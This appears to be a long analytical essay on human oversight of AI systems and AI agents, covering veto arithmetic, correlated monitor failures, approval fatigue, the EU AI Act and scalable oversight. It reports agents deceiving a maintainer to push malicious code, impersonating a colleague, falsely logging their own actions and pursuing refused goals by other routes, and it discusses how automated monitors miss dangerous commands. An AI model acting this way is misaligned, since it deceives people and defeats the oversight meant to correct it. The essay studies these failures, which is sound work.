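Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The AI gets 1 − *a* of all cases wrong and *a* of them right, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*

Suppose *a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.03. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 20 of the AI's 100 errors and wrongly overrides 27 of its 900 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3%. The 3% rate of harmful overrides outweighs the 20% correction rate because it applies to nine times as many cases.

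Now let a missed error cost *L* and a harmful override cost *k*. The reviewer prevents 20 losses of *L* and causes 27 losses of *k*, so review pays once *L*/*k* exceeds 27/20, or 1.35. In general, it pays when:

*L*/*k* > *ah* / [(1 − *a*)*c*]

If a bad release costs $10,000 and a needless delay costs $100, this reviewer prevents $200,000 of losses per 1,000 cases and causes $2,700 in delays. The reviewer is worth about $197 per case, minus the cost of their time, even though they lower accuracy.

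The same arithmetic applies to the heart-sound trial, where the AI was 90% reliable and harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones by about nine per 100 cases. If the physicians corrected half of the AI's errors, review would have been worthwhile only where a missed error did at least 2.8 times as much harm as a harmful override.

A human veto makes most sense when the worst result of blocking the AI is a delay. In other cases, a mistaken override can do serious harm. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators misled by their instruments thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the reactor core melted, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*.

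The cost of review matters too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that the software has read a figure correctly, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *e* the probability that it is wrong after review. Review has the lower expected cost only if:

*q* < 1 − *e* − *r*/*L*

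Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 2% of figures wrong. If an error costs $1,000, any figure with a *q* below 97.5% is worth reviewing. The cut-off falls to 73% if an error costs $20. Using one confidence threshold for every kind of figure would therefore waste reviewers' time on figures where errors are cheap or let expensive errors through.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested similar trade-offs on an environmental AI system that could pass cases to a person. Using a reviewer cost slightly more than full automation when a missed detection cost 5 units, but 19.2% less at 10 units and 78.4% less at 100 units.

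The study also simulated reviewers of different abilities. The AI alone was right on 92.7% of all cases and about 93% of those it would have passed to a reviewer. A reviewer who was right on 90% of the cases they received lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one who was right on 95% raised it to 93.6%. Even a good reviewer lowers accuracy if the AI would have done better on the same cases.

### Better AI raises the bar

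If the AI in the first example becomes 99.9% accurate and the reviewer's habits stay the same, *L*/*k* must exceed about 150 for the veto to be worth having. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer would correct two errors and overturn about 300 right answers. The table shows the break-even value of *L*/*k* for three reviewers.

| Reviewer | AI 90% accurate | AI 99% accurate | AI 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
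| Corrects 20% of errors, spoils 3% of right answers | 1.35 | 15 | 150 |
| Corrects 5% of errors, spoils 3% of right answers | 5.4 | 59 | 599 |
| Corrects 20% of errors, spoils 0.3% of right answers | 0.14 | 1.5 | 15 |

Reviewers' habits will probably change as errors become rarer. People tend to miss a larger share of rare errors, but they may also reject fewer right answers. If *c* and *h* fall in the same proportion, the break-even ratio doesn't change. If only *c* falls, the veto becomes much harder to justify.

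Reducing harmful overrides might keep a veto worthwhile. In the last row, cutting them to a tenth offsets nearly all of the effect of a tenfold drop in the AI's error rate. An organisation could also reduce *k* by having a colleague quickly check each rejection, so that a mistaken one wastes an hour instead of a week.

A ratio of 150 is not extreme when some errors are catastrophic, but high stakes justify a reviewer only if the reviewer catches the expensive errors. Suppose one error in 100 is sabotage that costs $1 million, and the other 99 are slips that cost $100 each. A reviewer who corrects 20% of errors saves about $2,020 per error on average if they catch both kinds at the same rate, but only $20 if all their corrections are slips. An organisation therefore needs to measure *c* separately for its most serious errors. It should also ask whether spending the money on something else,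 such as better automated tests, would prevent more harm.

Even a high ratio may only delay the point at which a reviewer stops being useful. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, automation eventually produces lower expected losses than a person with AI advice if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result assumes that the losses from the AI's remaining errors can be estimated in advance, which is hardest for failures that nobody has seen before.

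### Why layers of checking don't simply multiply

Organisations can put an automated monitor in front of the human reviewer. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of errors, and a reviewer working alone would miss 80%. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that 16% of errors will get past both.

That is correct only if the reviewer catches the errors the monitor misses as often as they catch the rest. If they catch only 5% of the errors the monitor misses, 19% of all errors get through. The table shows what happens to 100 errors in each case.

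| Who would catch the error | Reviewer and monitor miss errors independently | Reviewer and monitor tend to miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 19 |
| Only the monitor | 64 | 61 |
| Only the reviewer | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 16 | 19 |

The reviewer would catch 20 errors in either column, so a test of the reviewer alone would give the same result in both situations. To find out what the reviewer adds, the organisation has to test them on errors the monitor missed.

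*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) shows that the same applies to an AI that writes software and a checker that inspects it. If the AI tends to make flaws in the situations where the checker misses them, more flaws get through than one would expect from multiplying the AI's average flaw rate by the checker's average miss rate.

Engineers have long known not to assume that separate efforts fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently by people to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites a 2026 study of programs written by AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

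Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a reviewer misses the AI's own flaws with how often they miss flaws from another source. A reviewer who misses 60% of the AI's flaws but only 30% of the others has a ratio of 2, which means their failures coincide with the AI's. Seeded errors can therefore make a reviewer look more reliable than they are if those errors don't resemble the AI's real mistakes.

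Independence is also hard to prove. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through an invented hospital test of 1,000 cases. The doctor is wrong on 9.5% of cases, the AI on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. They could correct many of each other's mistakes, since always choosing the better of their two answers would leave only 1.5% of cases wrong. But a hospital that assumed their errors were independent would expect both to be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, less than half the actual rate.

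Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an AI tool if the doctor and the AI make the same errors more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With the error rates in their example, a doctor and an AI whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits, and in 60% of 20,000-case audits. Most organisations won't be able to collect that much evidence, so they should be cautious about any safety calculation that multiplies human and AI miss rates.

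### Independence from faults that AI systems share

AI models may fail in the same ways, which is another reason to keep a person among the checkers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If this trend continues, another AI monitor will add less protection than its test score suggests.

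People can catch some of the errors AI models make, at least in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis among its top five, individual physicians listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding a physician's answer improved results even when the answers of all five models were already combined. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer errors for a physician to correct. The study combined the physicians' and models' answers with a formula, so it doesn't show that physicians would have overruled the models at the right moments.

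Average accuracy can understate the value of independence, because some shared faults may never appear in ordinary tests. An attacker who corrupts training data used by both an AI system and its monitor could defeat both at once. Ghanem argues that an organisation therefore needs a way to stop the system without relying on the models.

That check need not always be a person. Ghanem accepts that conventional software tools and mathematical proofs can be independent of an AI for the faults they cover. A human check loses much of its independence if the reviewer reads the AI's verdict first. An AI's check can lose independence in the same way, so a second opinion from either may just repeat the first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first.

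### Reasons that don't depend on catching errors

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might play, only one of which is correcting errors. Others include explaining a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A regulator may want someone in one of these roles even if it lowers accuracy. In the first example, the drop would be 0.7 percentage points.

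One reason to involve people is that somebody has to decide what the system should do. An AI that screens benefit claims could apply unfair rules perfectly, and checking its answers against those rules would not reveal the unfairness. Individual cases can raise similar questions. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can take this into account.

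Legitimacy is a separate reason for a human veto. Someone who loses a benefit or receives a prison sentence may reasonably want another person to hear their objections and give reasons, even if an AI would have reached the same decision. Responsibility also matters, because a person who expects to answer for a system has an incentive to prevent harm. Current rules generally hold people or organisations responsible rather than the AI.

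These are good reasons to involve people, but most don't require a person to approve every output. Ghanem concludes that people must control the system's purpose, answer for its effects and be able to stop it, none of which requires approving individual actions. A right of appeal may do more for legitimacy than a hurried approval of each case, because the person hearing the appeal has a specific objection to consider. An organisation that justifies a veto on these grounds should therefore be able to explain why a person needs a veto rather than some other role.

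### Blame without control

Making someone responsible protects people only if that person can affect the outcome. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The operator absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

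In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the self-driving mode had switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. Before federal investigators published these findings, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash, so she may well have shared the blame. But people are bad at the job the driver had been given, which was to watch a system that usually needed no help and react within moments when it failed.

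Blaming the operator can also leave the underlying fault unfixed. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's navigation system let crew members transfer steering control without realising it, and the notice of who had control was in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. It later decided to replace the touchscreen controls after surveying crews.

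Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that the cause emerged over many months and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence comes from a few well-known cases, so it shows how blame can shift to operators but not how often.

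Ben Green examines 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they assign people oversight tasks that the evidence suggests they can't perform. The policies then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. The same objection applies to any legal duty of human oversight when nobody tests whether the overseer is effective.

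A human veto can increase errors if the false assurance it provides leads people to accept a less accurate AI system. Suppose a company would demand 95% accuracy from a system that runs without review, but accepts 90% because a person will check the outputs. If the reviewer corrects 20% of the errors, 8% of cases still contain an AI error, compared with 5% for the better system running alone. Any correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides would add to the errors.

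Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud shows that human review can reduce errors but still leave many. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when someone reviewed them. People may have reviewed different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review precisely. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If 44% of those findings were still wrong, fixing or withdrawing the system would prevent more harm than reviewing its findings.

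Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they adopt the algorithm. This answers the criticism of human review better than abolishing it would, because the criticism applies to reviewers whose effectiveness nobody has established. A reviewer with enough time, information and authority, and a measured record of catching serious errors, is not a moral crumple zone.

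### What a record of complementarity can show

Ferrario and colleagues offer one account of what such a record is worth. They consider, for example, a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor and an AI reached together. The patient can't check the diagnosis, but can reasonably accept it if the process that produced it usually gets diagnoses right. Past complementarity is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable.

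Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. A doctor who always followed a perfect AI would be reliable without improving on it. Two poor judges can show complementarity and still be unreliable, so Ferrario and colleagues want other evidence, including tests under realistic conditions, reviewer training, and monitoring after the AI changes.

They illustrate this with a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recorded robbery calls with suspects' voices. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves results only slightly. Each extra comparison takes scarce time, and the examiner must document it well enough to defend it in court. The laboratory can reasonably rely on peer review, proficiency tests and strict limits on which recordings it accepts, without pursuing every possible gain from complementarity.

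Their measure of whether complementarity is worth its cost is:

net gain = reduction in loss − *λ* × cost of the collaboration

Here *λ* is the smallest improvement the organisation will accept per unit of cost. If reviewing 1,000 cases takes 50 hours and prevents three errors, it prevents 0.06 errors per hour and is worthwhile only if *λ* is below 0.06. Organisations may reasonably choose different values, so Ferrario and colleagues say each organisation should disclose and justify its choice. Their definition also allows measures of loss other than the error rate. If the loss reflects *L* and *k*, the reviewer in the first example can improve on the AI alone despite lowering accuracy.

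Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, because organisations would then optimise a narrow measure and neglect the reliability of the whole process. That is sensible, but assessing the whole process has a weakness too, because an organisation can produce training records, written procedures and a named reviewer much more easily than evidence that the reviewer catches anything. If the reviewer is there to stop dangerous errors, those documents can't replace a measurement of how many the reviewer stops.

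## Does human approval make AI agents and high-risk systems safe?

People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent each received one clearly dangerous request among the routine ones. Only 13.6% refused it. The task is difficult partly because approving actions differs from checking a single answer, such as a diagnosis or a mark.

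### Why actions are harder to check than answers

An agent works through many steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, so an approver who started watching during that time would have found nothing to refuse.

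Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents usually ignored this evidence, though an attentive person might have used it. However, an AI model did this analysis, and only on failed runs, whereas an approver has to spot the same evidence without knowing that anything is wrong.

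The approver also sees only part of what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't give users enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

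Anthropic says developers who handle approval requests must make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. The effects of a wrong approval may also be permanent. An engineer who accepts a wrong answer can sometimes correct it before anyone uses it, but nobody can recall confidential data once an agent has published it.

Finally, approvers often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant ordered food through an agent whose log reported adding three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. AI monitors can be misled in the same way. Human approvers usually read the agent's messages, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its engineers hide them from the model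 that checks the agent's commands, so that the messages can't lead it to a bad decision.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it works or after it has finished.

| Form of oversight | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | Judge every request separately, often without seeing its effects | People tire and start approving out of habit |
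| Intervene by exception | Follow the agent's work, notice trouble and interrupt in time | Nobody may be watching when the harmful step comes |
| Review afterwards | Work out what the agent did and check the result | The harm may already have happened |

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tend to stop approving each step and intervene only when needed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, adds that experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

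More interruptions don't necessarily mean more safety, because people interrupt for many reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they most often step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Intervention by exception may therefore keep the work on course without stopping many dangerous actions.

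Refusing one step doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another route. This can be useful if the agent finds a safer method. But if the user objected to the purpose of the action, they may have to recognise the same plan in a different form and refuse it again.

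Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished gives people more time, and finished work is easier to understand than a stream of commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Fewer than four in ten of their reviews ended in approval, so they were not accepting everything.

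The reviewers did become more lenient. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became most lenient also cut their comments the most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of its quality.

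### What people catch when they check an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent can browse the web, write code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. Together, the participants and agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 finished attempts at adding a pizza to a shopping cart, 5 of 10 at listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 at comparing aquarium passes with day tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent guessed a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent didn't do the tasks alone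 for comparison, so these results can't show how much the participants helped.

The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. Participants caught 39% of wrong outputs with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements plus the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy summary of steps can hide a mistake in one of them. However, the study used different tasks for each format, which may explain the ranking, and collected only about 23 judgements of wrong outputs per format.

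The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks, half with Magentic-UI's usual display and half with a new one built around the checklist. Half of the outputs were wrong. The table's counts of errors caught and right outputs rejected are calculated from the published averages.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
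| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from fewer harmful overrides. Participants caught no more errors with the new display, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The display may have encouraged this by showing a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was false. The study had too few participants to rule out either a useful gain or a loss in accuracy, and the increase in confidence was only just statistically significant.

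People in everyday work would probably catch fewer errors. These participants knew their job was to look for mistakes, spent about four minutes on each task, and could search the web to redo it themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life, especially when little was at stake.

### How often people approve agents' requests

Anthropic reported in its earlier article that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in its August 2026 article that they accepted 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may disagree with plans more often, though a plan also gives them more to judge than a single command.

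In a quarter of interactive sessions, users started Claude Code in a mode that skips approvals altogether, another sign that people want fewer requests. *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's article about the coding tool Cursor, likewise says that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests, but gives no figures. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

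Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful when approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

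Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without checking them closely. This is consistent with the idea that people check better when they have something specific to look at. The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their habits, and the sample wasn't representative, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

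Anthropic's test with planted commands is more informative because it measured whether people caught something dangerous. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a dangerous command that would not run. They also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an AI check that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The published figures break down as follows.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
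|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check stopped 89% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals as a second layer would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's.

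The test leaves out a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant. The testers were not working on their own code or projects, and a careless click could do no real damage. When Anthropic earlier tried a version of the automated check on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work would know whether that included deleting the work's history.

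Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its article omits how often the testers refused harmless commands. The earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, so the check appears to make few harmful overrides. Because the check is an AI model, it might share blind spots with the agent that a test with obvious dangers wouldn't reveal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

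These results are a good reason to stop asking people to approve every command, but not to remove human approval altogether. An organisation could let an automated check handle routine actions and reserve human approval for the few that could do serious harm. Reviewers would then have more time to find out what each action does. It is not yet known whether this improves the catch rate, and the requests that reach reviewers would need to include the ones the automated check gets wrong.

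### How much review a reliability target requires

An organisation can also let an agent finish its work and send only the doubtful cases to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many cases would need human review for 16 AI systems that audited medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and any case below a chosen score would go to a clinician.

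The researchers used 375 cases to choose the cut-off for each system and another 375 to test it. They required strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of cases would end with the right verdict. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review.

| | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Lowest clinician accuracy that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
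| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were right. So an organisation can't use an agent's accuracy alone to predict how many reviewers it will need.

But no clinician reviewed any cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right on 90% of the cases they received. If the true figure were 75%, Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target with the same amount of review, but GPT-5.4 would not. The assumption also limits the combined reliability of agent and clinicians to 90% when the agent is less accurate than the clinicians. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

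The 90% figure may be optimistic because clinicians see only the cases on which the agent is least confident, and Xu and colleagues found that such cases tend to be hard for people too. Their raters were not clinicians, so the comparison is loose. Before relying on a calculation like this one, a hospital would need to measure how well its own reviewers do on the cases it plans to send them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

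Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent design gradually undermines the abilities people need for oversight. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

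Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than a person can examine, so people begin to approve them out of habit. People also lose some of the skill they need to recognise the agent's mistakes, because the agent now does the work. Their approvals may then become training data, which could teach future agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought.

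The evidence for fading attention is fairly good. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that followed 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may occur because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, and so make up more of the later group. Yu and colleagues also found a fall in comments, which is consistent with fading attention, although better code could explain it.

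The evidence that overseers lose skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, and developers' own reports that they struggle to stay engaged. Neither measures whether someone who has overseen agents for months catches fewer errors than before. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that people may adapt, though these users could also be giving it harder tasks.

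The effect of oversight on people's skills also depends on whether they check the work or just delegate it. The fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues were more accurate in a later round, after many of them had gained practice. They had to look for evidence and reach their own verdicts, which probably exercised the relevant skills. Someone who approves commands without investigating them gets no such practice. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer's skills is therefore too broad, but it is plausible for the passive approval that many agents now ask for.

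The proposed effect on training is the least certain step. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, based on research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them. They don't show that careless approvals have made any agent harder to oversee. A developer could reduce the risk by checking a sample of approved actions before training on the approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools can help, but point out that a clearer display won't restore the attention of someone who has been approving requests for hours. They also recommend changing the job itself, with breaks, rotating reviewers, regular practice without AI, and seeded errors, which they call "canaries". They suggest keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Many of these ideas have support in other fields, but the paper doesn't test them on people who oversee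 agents.

To test this directly, researchers would assign some developers to work with agents and others to work without them for several months, then ask both groups to find the same seeded errors. They could separate fatigue from loss of skill by testing the developers both when rested and at the end of a long session.

### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from making a harmful change to public software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes the case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had been testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards against misuse.

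In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used deception to pressure its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

Human review succeeded in this case. The maintainer faced active deception and still made the right decision before the change took effect. A person can therefore provide protection when an agent's developer and operator have both failed to prevent harmful behaviour.

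This case can't show how often a person would catch such an attempt. If we treat it as one attempt and one catch, it is statistically compatible with a true catch rate as low as 5%. Another maintainer might have been busier or more trusting. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested "on human vigilance".

The maintainer was also in a better position than most people who approve an agent's actions. They weren't relying on the agent to finish a task, and they could examine a specific change to a project they knew. They had little to lose by refusing an unexpected contribution. A developer who is halfway through a task and receives yet another request has more reason to approve it.

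AISI's staff were not watching the agents closely enough to stop them. The behaviour occurred between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it when its general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. AISI is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, so that it depends less on outsiders noticing problems.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

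Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and some AI in products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't generally govern the approval requests that developers see.

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

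Article 14 names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But awareness didn't stop the students in Skitka's flight simulation from following wrong instructions, and it wasn't associated with more careful approval among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues. A supplier could satisfy that wording with a warning or a training course that has little effect on what overseers do.

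The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two checks are likely to catch more errors than one, but two people who look at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

Article 14 does not explicitly require proof that overseers catch errors. It sets no minimum catch rate and mandates no test with seeded errors. Other parts of the Act require suppliers to test their systems and document their assessment of the oversight measures, and organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. A regulator might argue that nobody can call oversight "effective" without evidence that it works, but the text doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

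Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest a more demanding standard, which judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also distinguish overseers who check single outputs in real time from those who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and from those who check that the organisation is following the law. A radiologist may correct one faulty report without noticing that the system has become less accurate for a group of patients. Under this standard, a supplier would need to compare outcomes with and without the planned oversight, and test each kind of overseer on the failures they are supposed to catch.

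Most of the original law's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

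## Can scalable oversight work if people rarely correct AI?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a competent person with enough time and authority can recognise a wrong output. This assumption is less likely to hold as AI systems take on work their overseers couldn't do themselves. Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, usually by giving the supervisors AI help. But Shi and colleagues found that both forms of AI help they tested made people worse at correcting AI, so scalable oversight needs kinds of help that don't have this effect.

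### The problem and the usual test

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight that stress different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI. For example, a company might have a million answers to grade but only enough experts to grade a thousand. Bowman and colleagues (2022) are concerned with systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Hiring more graders doesn't solve that problem, because a grader with unlimited time might still not see what is wrong.

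Researchers can't tell whether an oversight method works on questions whose answers nobody knows. Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, known as sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and on which an AI is knowledgeable but unreliable. The non-experts answer them with the AI's help, without consulting the experts, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. If the non-experts do well, the same method might work on questions that no expert can answer.

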